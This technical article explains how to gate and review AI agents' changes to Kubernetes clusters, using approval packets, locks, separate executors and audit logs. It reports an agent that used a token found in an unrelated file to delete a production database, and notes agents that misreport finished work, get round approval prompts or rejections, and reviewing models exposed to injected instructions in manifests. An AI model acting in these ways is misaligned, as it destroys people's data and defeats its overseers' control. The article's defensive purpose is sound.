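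A team can test its own reviewers much as Anthropic did. The gate occasionally shows them a proposal with a planted fault, such as a missing variable, and discards any approval. Reviewers should know that such tests happen. The team will need many trials before it trusts the result, since Odmark and colleagues found that small samples in their own experiments had overstated effects about threefold.

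### Language models as reviewers

In Anthropic's experiment, a model-based classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its block rate didn't fall in long sessions. Anthropic also describes an internal case in which an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods and queued deletions that would have ended running training jobs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

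Those commands were visibly dangerous, but a Deployment without `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT` looks ordinary, so the 89 percent figure doesn't indicate how often a model would notice the missing setting.

Research on language models and Kubernetes files has mostly used general rules as the standard. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026) trains language models on the findings of several rule-based scanners to detect misconfigurations, and names only one earlier work on the problem. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) uses models to repair faulty files and counts a repair as correct if the file is valid and the scanners no longer report problems. The agent's `checkout` manifest could meet that standard and still break payments. The same paper runs a rule-based program before and after the model, to make the repairs that rules can handle and to check the model's output.

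Models may also have trouble with effects elsewhere in a system. InfoQ's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Kubernetes* (2026) reports on an engineer who gave coding agents real bugs from the Kubernetes source code. The agents could fix isolated bugs but often struggled with system-wide impact. This is weak evidence because reviewing a manifest is a different task from fixing bugs.

A second model is therefore most useful as an extra check that can block a change or send it to a person, but can't release a production change alone. It should receive the engineer's original request along with the gate's output, because the most useful problem it can catch here is that nobody asked for a new image. Using a different model from the agent's may reduce shared mistakes. The reviewing model should have no tools or credentials, since a label or annotation in the manifest could contain instructions meant to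 manipulate it.

### Approving every change or only some

The argument for having a person approve every change is that rules miss some problems, such as the loss of `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT`. kagent's developers recommend approval for any operation that changes the cluster's state. Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code for most subscribers but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Wu and colleagues found that 65 percent of developers wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

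One argument against having a person approve every change is that reviewers have limited attention. If a reviewer has to approve forty label changes before the one that deletes a database, the experiments give little reason to expect them to catch it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce. Review also delays urgent fixes, so `checkout` keeps crashing while its fix waits for approval.

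AAIF, a Linux Foundation project on AI agents, goes further and calls pull requests with human review of every infrastructure change "the ultimate bottleneck". Its example is an agent that needs a temporary Python environment to process data. That argument is sound for an isolated namespace that holds nothing of value, but not for a payment service.

For production, the better arrangement is to let a fixed rule pass a narrow set of changes and to give people more time for the rest. The rule should list what may pass instead of what must stop, so that an edit nobody foresaw goes to a person. It might pass a change only if it meets all of these conditions:

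- The preview succeeded, with no policy warnings and no missing parts.
- The computed diff changes only fields on a short list, such as the replica count, and only within fixed limits.
- The object is in a namespace that the team has chosen for automatic changes.
- The change deletes nothing, and a tested command can undo it.
- Earlier automatic changes to the same object haven't used up a daily limit.

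The agent's `checkout` manifest would go to a person because it changes the image and removes a variable. Even a memory increase alone should go to a person, because it can stall a rollout or lead an autoscaler to remove Pods.

The team shouldn't build this list from what reviewers usually approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. Someone should also check a sample of the automatic changes each week, because a mistake in the rule would otherwise repeat unnoticed.

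### Where current tools ask for approval

In kagent, the person who defines an agent lists the tools it may call and, separately, those that need approval. kagent's tutorial lets five read-only tools run freely and requires approval for three that write:

```yaml
requireApproval:
- k8s_apply_manifest
- k8s_delete_resource
- k8s_patch_resource
```

When the agent calls one of these tools, the agent pauses and the reviewer sees the tool's name, its arguments and two buttons, Approve and Reject. For an apply, the arguments include the full manifest. The reviewer of `checkout` would have nothing to compare the manifest with, so they couldn't tell that `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT` was missing. For the deletion, the reviewer would see little more than the name `shop-old`.

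In kagent, any tool that isn't listed in `requireApproval` runs without approval. kagent rejects a definition that lists a tool the agent doesn't have, but if someone gives the agent a new write tool and forgets to list it, the agent can use it without approval.

kubectl-ai asks for confirmation before it runs a command that modifies resources. Google Cloud's *kubectl-ai*, the project's README, lists a setting named `skipPermissions` that turns this off and is false by default. The tool works in terms of commands. In Google's *Managing Kubernetes with kubectl-ai, an AI powered Kubernetes Assistant*, it prints `kubectl create deployment nginx --image=nginx --replicas=2` as it runs, and that line covers everything the user requested. The line `kubectl apply -f checkout.yaml` would give a reviewer only a file name. The tutorial runs its example with `--skip-permissions`, so nobody confirms it.

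Some tools let the model decide when to ask a person. kube-q, a chat tool for Kubernetes, shows the pending kubectl command in an approval panel, but its AI backend chooses which actions need approval. *KubeIntellect* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, 2025) describes a system that consults a person when the model identifies ambiguity or uncertainty. A model that is wrongly confident about `shop-old` may not ask, so a fixed list of operations that require approval is safer.

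Under GitOps, merging a pull request approves the change. The reviewer sees which lines changed in the repository's files, including the removal of `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT`, but sees a comparison with the live cluster only if the team's pipeline adds one.

| Approval step | What starts it | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| kagent | A call to a listed tool | The tool's arguments, including the manifest for an apply |
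| kubectl-ai | A command that modifies resources | The command |
| kube-q | The AI backend's choice | The command |
| Pull request | Every proposed merge | A text diff of the files, plus whatever the pipeline adds |

None of the first three documents a computed diff, so a team that wants one has to build it into the gate.

A confirmation prompt also doesn't guarantee that a person reviewed the change, because the prompt can be disabled or answered by a program. Nirmata's command-line assistant and kubectl-ai each have a flag that disables their prompts. Ordinary kubectl has an interactive option for deletions that requires a typed "yes", but in the test plan in Kubernetes' *KEP-3895*, a program supplies that answer. An agent with access to the terminal could do the same. Approval is harder to bypass if the agent has no write credentials and the gate applies the change only after a person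 has approved it somewhere the agent can't reach.

### What a reviewer needs beyond a correct diff

Nadav Erell, chief executive of the software company Skyhook, argues in a September 2026 KubeFM interview, *The Missing Interface for Kubernetes AI Agents*, that a YAML diff isn't enough for a pull request, because the YAML in the repository isn't what reaches the cluster. If a team stores Helm templates, a one-line edit to their settings can change twenty objects. Erell therefore wants reviewers to see the rendered diff, which compares the finished manifests before and after the edit. `kubectl diff` also includes default values, webhook edits and the live state.

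Erell also asks for evidence of the fault that the change should fix, so that a reviewer can judge whether the fix matches it. He wants a statement of what should happen after the merge too, so that someone can check it. He points out that Kubernetes deletes events after an hour by default, so the gate should copy the relevant ones when the agent makes its proposal. Otherwise the record of the crashes may be gone by the time a reviewer opens the proposal.

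Skyhook sells tools in this area, so Erell has a commercial interest in the argument. But it holds for the agent's change to `checkout`, because the diff, though accurate in every line, doesn't show whether the containers ran out of memory or whether six larger ones will fit on the nodes.

### The review packet

A review packet puts the evidence for one change in one place. It should contain these parts:

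| Part | Who supplies it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster, object and exact command | Gate | What will run, and where? |
| Raw diff, with lines the agent didn't write marked | Gate | Which fields will change? |
| Policy results, including warnings and audit-only violations | Gate | Does it break a rule? |
| Deletion inventory | Gate | What else will disappear? |
| Affected workloads, rollout strategy and free capacity | Gate | What will controllers do? |
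| Evidence of the fault | Gate, from events and logs | Is there a problem that this fixes? |
| Rollback step and what it can't restore | Gate, from a tested template | Can the team undo it? |
| Stated reason and expected result | Agent | What is the agent trying to do? |

The agent supplies only the last part because a summary can leave out the line that matters. For `checkout`, it might write "raises memory to stop the out-of-memory crashes", which is true but omits the new version and the lost variable. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41 percent of developers said agents often claimed to have finished work when parts were missing or broken.

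kubemend, an open-source repair agent, follows the same principle. It can only open pull requests, and before it asks for approval it renders the manifests, checks them against Kyverno policies, compares them with the live cluster, and checks the scope of the change and the remaining quota. It never relies on the model's own claim of success. Its developers say that it isn't ready for production.

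The packet for `checkout` might begin like this, with the full diff below it:

```
CHANGE 1 OF 2   kubectl apply -f checkout.yaml
TARGET          cluster shop-production, Deployment shop/checkout
DIFF            image      2.4.1 -> 2.5.0
                memory     1Gi -> 3Gi
                env        PAYMENT_TIMEOUT removed
                annotation cost-center added (not in the manifest)
POLICY          WARNING: image changes need a release ticket
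DELETES         no objects named in the request
AFFECTS         6 Pods replaced, at least 5 kept available
                nodes with 3Gi free: 0 of 10
FAULT           6 containers killed for lack of memory since 09:00
ROLLBACK        kubectl rollout undo deployment/checkout -n shop
                restores the Pod template only

FROM THE AGENT, NOT CHECKED
Reason          Raises memory to stop the out-of-memory crashes
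Expected        6 Pods ready within 15 minutes, no further kills
```

A program generates the short list under `DIFF` by comparing the two versions of the object, so it can't leave out a field for seeming unimportant. The agent's text comes last because a reviewer who reads a plausible explanation first may check the diff only for the changes it mentions.

The packet for `shop-old` is mostly inventory. Under `ROLLBACK`, it has to state that no command will bring back the three disks and name the latest backup that someone has successfully restored. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts make reversibility clearer, and the `ROLLBACK` line is probably the most important one in this packet.

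If a check fails or can't run, the packet should show that part as missing, because a blank space under `POLICY` would look the same as a clean result. The gate also has to mask any passwords in the packet.

Short diffs are easier to review. More than half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found large or multi-file changes hard to review. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) describes a way to keep diffs small. The agent names a field and a new value, and an ordinary program makes that edit without changing any other character in the file, or rejects the request if the target is ambiguous. The agent can't merge the result. The first version handles single values such as image tags, memory requests and environment values. With this method, the agent couldn't have accidentally dropped `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT` while rewriting the file.

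It also makes sense to group related steps into one packet instead of sending a prompt for each command. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that they read plans, but it doesn't prove that they catch more dangers, because they may reject many plans simply to get a different design. The packet still has to contain the exact command and preview for each step.

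### Approve, edit or reject

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for permission, describes interfaces that let the reviewer edit an action before approving it. Such an interface would suit `checkout`, where the reviewer could keep the memory increase and restore the other lines. But the edited manifest is a new proposal, so the gate has to rerun every check before anyone applies it.

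A reviewer who rejects a change should give a reason. kagent passes that reason back to the model, which can then adapt its next attempt. But an agent told only that it may not delete the `shop-old` namespace might instead delete the objects inside it one by one. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. The gate could offer reviewers both options and, if they choose the second, refuse any further change to the namespace until a person lifts the block.

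## Making sure the approved change is the one that runs

Suppose the reviewer of `checkout` puts `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT` back into the manifest, the team adds nodes with enough free memory, and the reviewer approves the larger memory request and the new image. The approval covers one file, previewed against one state of the cluster. The result can still differ from what the reviewer approved if someone changes the cluster after the preview, the agent submits a different file, or a change reaches the cluster by a route that has no preview.

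### When someone edits `checkout` after the preview

In this timeline, a colleague releases an urgent fix while the agent's proposal waits for review:

| Time | Event | Live image | resourceVersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The gate runs `kubectl diff`, which shows the image changing from 2.4.1 to 2.5.0 | 2.4.1 | 48210 |
| 10:20 | Another engineer releases 2.4.2, which stops the shop from charging some customers twice | 2.4.2 | 48377 |
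| 10:40 | The reviewer approves the diff from 10:00 | 2.4.2 | 48377 |
| 10:41 | The gate sends the agent's manifest | Depends on the request | Depends on the request |

If the team built version 2.5.0 before it wrote the fix, the agent's manifest would bring the double charges back.

The resourceVersion can prevent this. A client can send the value it read along with its change, and the API server accepts the change only if that value is still current. Otherwise, it returns HTTP 409 Conflict. This check doesn't stop anyone from editing the object in the meantime. Clients are responsible for sending the value when they replace an object with PUT. An ordinary patch doesn't include it, so the API server applies the patch to whatever version it finds. `kubectl diff` adds the value to its dry run, but `kubectl apply` doesn't add it to the real patch.

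| Request at 10:41 | Result |
|---|---|
| `kubectl apply` | Succeeds, and 2.5.0 replaces the fix |
| `kubectl apply --server-side` | Fails, because the other engineer's tool now owns the image field |
| The same command with `--force-conflicts` | Succeeds, and 2.5.0 replaces the fix |
| A patch or PUT with resourceVersion 48210 | Fails with 409 Conflict |

If a gate gets a conflict when it applies a change, it should preview the change again. Kubernetes' *API Conventions* advises a client that gets a 409 to read the object again, redo its change and resubmit it. That works for a controller, which calculates its change from the current state, but a gate that did this would replace 2.4.2 with 2.5.0, a change nobody had reviewed. The gate shouldn't force the change either, because it doesn't own `checkout`. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* recommends forcing for controllers that own the objects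 they manage. Strimzi's Kafka operator, for example, logs an ownership conflict and retries with force.

Field ownership also protects less than the resourceVersion check does. Suppose the other engineer had changed the update strategy to `Recreate` instead of the image. The agent's manifest doesn't contain that field, so server-side apply would succeed, and the rollout would stop all six Pods at once. The resourceVersion check would catch the edit because it covers the whole object.

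An object's resourceVersion changes when its status does, including each time a crash changes the number of available `checkout` Pods. A lock based on the resourceVersion from 10:00 would probably fail by 10:40 even if nobody had edited anything. The gate should use the lock only for the seconds between a final preview and the apply. It can cover the longer wait before that by comparing the final preview with the approved one.

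A JSON Patch, a list of operations on named fields, can set narrower conditions. This one raises the memory request only if the first container is `checkout` and still requests 1Gi:

```json
[
  {"op": "test", "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/name",
   "value": "checkout"},
  {"op": "test",
   "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/resources/requests/memory",
   "value": "1Gi"},
  {"op": "replace",
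   "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/resources/requests/memory",
   "value": "3Gi"}
]
```

If either test fails, the API server rejects the whole patch. Status changes don't make the tests fail, but a switch to `Recreate` wouldn't either, unless the patch also tested that field.

### Why a lock doesn't cover a set of changes

Kubernetes has no transactions that span multiple objects, so the gate can only lock each request separately. The API server checks each lock when that request arrives.

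Suppose the fix moves `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT` into an existing ConfigMap and makes the Deployment read it from there. The gate checks both objects, finds them unchanged and updates the Deployment. A colleague then edits the ConfigMap, so the API server rejects the gate's ConfigMap update with a 409. The Deployment now refers to a setting that doesn't exist, so its new Pods can't start. Updating the ConfigMap first would have been safer, because the new setting does nothing until the Deployment refers to it.

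A gate should therefore change an object before changing anything that depends on it, leave irreversible steps until last, and stop at the first error. It should also report which requests succeeded. For the agent's proposal, that means applying `checkout`, checking that payments work, and only then deleting `shop-old`.

Delete requests have their own lock. According to Kubernetes' *Delete Options*, a request can name the UID and resourceVersion that the object must have, and the API server returns a 409 if they don't match:

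```
DELETE /api/v1/namespaces/shop-old

{"apiVersion": "v1", "kind": "DeleteOptions",
 "preconditions": {"uid": "9b0e6c1a-52d7-4f0b-8a3e-6d1c7be2f904"}}
```

If someone has created a new namespace under the old name since the approval, the UID check prevents its deletion. The check doesn't detect changes to the contents, because adding a database to `shop-old` doesn't change the Namespace object. The gate therefore has to repeat the inventory just before the deletion and stop if anything has changed. It can request only metadata, which includes names, UIDs and owners but not the values of Secrets. Operators can add a temporary admission rule that rejects create requests in `shop-old` to keep new objects out between the inventory and the deletion.

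### Storing the approved file and running it separately

An agent doesn't need bad intentions to submit the wrong file. If someone tells it to apply the approved manifest, the model may write the file again and leave out `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT` a second time. Approving the command `kubectl apply -f checkout.yaml` doesn't help, because the file can change before the command runs. The gate needs to store the approved file and have another program apply it:

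1. During the preview, the gate saves the manifest, the live object, the future object, the cluster's name and the command's options in a place where the agent can't write. It also computes a hash of each file, a short value that changes if the file does.
2. The reviewer approves those files. The gate records their hashes, the reviewer's name and an expiry time.
3. A separate program, the executor, receives only the number of the approval. It loads the stored files and checks their hashes and the expiry time.
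4. The executor repeats the preview in the same apply mode and stops if the result differs from the approved one.
5. It sends the real request with the resourceVersion from that last preview, then marks the approval as used.

The untested sketch below covers the checks and the apply step. It assumes that the team manages `checkout` with server-side apply, that the gate stores the manifest as JSON, and that the executor's credentials work only on the approved cluster.

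```bash
set -euo pipefail
cd /approved/4127
sha256sum --check --quiet hashes
test "$(date +%s)" -lt "$(cat expires)"

work=$(mktemp -d)
mode=(--server-side --field-manager=ops-agent)
clean='del(.status, .metadata.resourceVersion, .metadata.managedFields)'

kubectl get deployment checkout -n shop -o json > "$work/live.json"
version=$(jq -r .metadata.resourceVersion "$work/live.json")
jq --arg v "$version" '.metadata.resourceVersion = $v' \
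  manifest.json > "$work/locked.json"
kubectl apply "${mode[@]}" --dry-run=server -o json \
  -f "$work/locked.json" > "$work/future.json"

cmp live.json   <(jq -S "$clean" "$work/live.json")
cmp future.json <(jq -S "$clean" "$work/future.json")
kubectl apply "${mode[@]}" -f "$work/locked.json"
```

The `clean` filter removes fields that change even when nobody edits the object, and the gate has to use the same filter when it saves the approved versions. The filter keeps `generation`, so the script stops if the spec has changed in any way since the preview, including the switch to `Recreate`. Comparing only the diff lines that show the agent's edits would miss that switch.

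If the real apply returns a 409, the executor can safely start again from the read, because doing so repeats both comparisons. If either comparison fails, the proposal goes back to the reviewer. This could happen often if an autoscaler keeps changing the replica count, so a team might let the comparison ignore replica counts within a fixed range.

Client-side apply needs a different way to detect changes made after the preview, because kubectl would copy a resourceVersion in the manifest into the last-applied annotation, where it can break later applies. The executor can calculate the patch itself and add the resourceVersion to it, or accept that the object could change in the few seconds between the last preview and the apply.

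A different program can run even when the hash matches, because the manifest refers to the image by the tag `2.5.0`, and someone with access to the registry can point that tag at another image. A reference that ends in a digest, such as `checkout@sha256:...`, always refers to the same image. The gate should replace the tag with the digest before the preview, so the reviewer approves the image the nodes will download.

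Approvals should also expire, because the comparisons cover only two versions of one object and won't show that the nodes have filled up or that another team has started using `orders-db`. An hour is a reasonable limit for `checkout`, since free memory can change in minutes. An approval for `shop-old` could last until the end of an agreed maintenance window. Each approval should work only once. Otherwise, if the team rolls `checkout` back because payments fail, an automatic retry could apply the same change again.

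### How GitOps compares

Git identifies every commit by a hash, so a GitOps controller can apply exactly what the team merged. The team still has to make sure reviewers saw the final version. If the agent pushes another commit after approval, the repository should cancel the approval. Merging can also combine the agent's edit with changes that reached the main branch after the review.

| | Separate executor | GitOps |
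|---|---|---|
| What identifies the change | Hashes of the stored files | A commit hash |
| What the reviewer approves | The file and its effect on the live object | The file, and a live diff if the pipeline made one |
| Age of the live diff when the change runs | Seconds | Possibly days |
| If someone has edited the live object | The executor stops | The controller may overwrite the edit |

The third row shows the main weakness of GitOps here. A pipeline may run `kubectl diff` when the agent opens its pull request on Monday, and the team may merge it on Thursday. Repeating the diff just before the merge, and blocking the merge if the result has changed, removes most of that delay, but not the time between the merge and the controller's next synchronization.

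### A deletion that bypassed every check

None of this helps if the agent finds another way to make the change. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. This happened on the cloud platform Railway and didn't involve Kubernetes, but the same kind of bypass could happen in a cluster.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes an incident involving the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that Crane had created for managing domain names but that also allowed deleting volumes. It used the token to delete the production volume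 with one API call.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the API, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

Crane wrote that Railway didn't offer tokens with limited permissions, while Abdelwahab lists several narrower scopes and says this token had the broadest one. He concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice clear.

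Sources also differ on how much data PocketOS got back. Crane's first post says that the company had restored a three-month-old backup and had significant gaps. The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation* repeats this, and Techzine reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover data from recent months. Railway then recovered more. Abdelwahab says that the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes an April 27 post by Crane and describes the recovery as apparently complete. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) says only that Railway recovered a more recent backup and that operations were back to normal. The early reports probably describe the situation before Railway's recovery. The claim that nothing was lost is based mainly on Railway's account, because Crane's April 27 post, as quoted,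 confirms that data was recovered but not that all of it was.

For the shop, an equivalent token might be an engineer's kubectl configuration on the same laptop, or a cloud key that can delete the disks of `orders-db` without contacting the API server. Removing write verbs from the agent's service account doesn't affect either one. The agent should run in an environment without those credentials, and the team should search that environment for others before relying on the gate. Putting the protection in the service that performs the deletion, as Railway did, also helps because it then applies to every caller.

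Kubernetes has one kind of deletion that nobody can preview. An alpha option, off by default, lets an administrator delete an object that the API server can no longer read. The request can't include the dry-run setting or preconditions, and it requires the `unsafe-delete-ignore-read-errors` permission, which no agent should have.

### Finding writes that nobody approved

The API server's audit log can reveal changes that bypassed the gate, provided that the operators have turned it on. The log records the time, account, verb and object of each request. This untested command lists successful writes to the namespace `shop`, as well as any to the Namespace object `shop-old`:

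```bash
jq -r 'select(.stage == "ResponseComplete" and .responseStatus.code < 300)
  | select(.verb | IN("create","update","patch","delete","deletecollection"))
  | select(.requestURI | test("[?&]dryRun=All(&|$)") | not)
  | select(.objectRef.namespace == "shop" or .objectRef.name == "shop-old")
  | [.requestReceivedTimestamp, .user.username, .verb,
     .objectRef.resource, .objectRef.name] | @tsv' audit.log
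```

A script can then compare the list with the gate's approvals. For one day, the result might look like this:

| Time | Account | Write | Matching approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:41 | `change-executor` | Patch `checkout` | 4127 |
| 10:58 | Autoscaler | Update the scale of `checkout` | None needed |
| 11:20 | An engineer | Patch `checkout` | None |
| 14:03 | `change-executor` | Delete `shop-old` | None |

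The engineer's patch may have been an emergency fix, so the team should ask about it and record the reason. The last line is more serious because the executor should never act without an approval. It could mean a bug in the executor or stolen credentials. The script should match the content of the change as well as the object's name. Otherwise, an unapproved patch to `checkout` sent a minute after an approved one could be mistaken for it. Matching the content requires the log to include request bodies.

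Request bodies also help identify dry-run deletions, because kubectl puts a delete request's dry-run setting in the body, not the URL. Without the body, a preview of deleting `shop-old` looks the same as an actual deletion. Bodies can contain passwords, so many operators leave them out for Secrets.

An object's `managedFields` also record when each tool last wrote to it, but this is weaker evidence because the client chooses the tool's name, so any program could call itself `ops-agent`. The audit log identifies the account that made each change. It doesn't include changes made directly through the cloud provider, so the team has to compare the provider's log with the approvals too. The agent shouldn't be able to edit either log.

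### What to verify after the apply

When `kubectl apply` succeeds, the executor should read `checkout` again and compare it with the approved future object, in case a webhook has added something new. The executor should then check a few things that no preview could establish:

- The Deployment's `observedGeneration` has reached its `generation`, which means that the controller has processed the new spec.
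- The Pods run the approved image. Their status includes an `imageID`, which normally contains the digest.
- The result matches the packet's expectation: six Pods ready, no further memory kills and payments succeeding.
- A second `kubectl diff` an hour later still returns 0. If it doesn't, another person or controller has changed a field that the agent set.

After deleting `shop-old`, the executor checks that the namespace is gone and not stuck in `Terminating`. It also lists the volumes to confirm that any disk the team meant to keep still exists.

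Rolling back a failed `checkout` release is another change to the cluster, so it also needs approval. The reviewer can give that approval in advance, so nobody has to wait for it while payments are down. Before running `kubectl rollout undo`, the executor has to confirm that the version it deployed is still the latest. The command restores the previous revision, so if a colleague has already released a fix, it would bring back the agent's faulty version.
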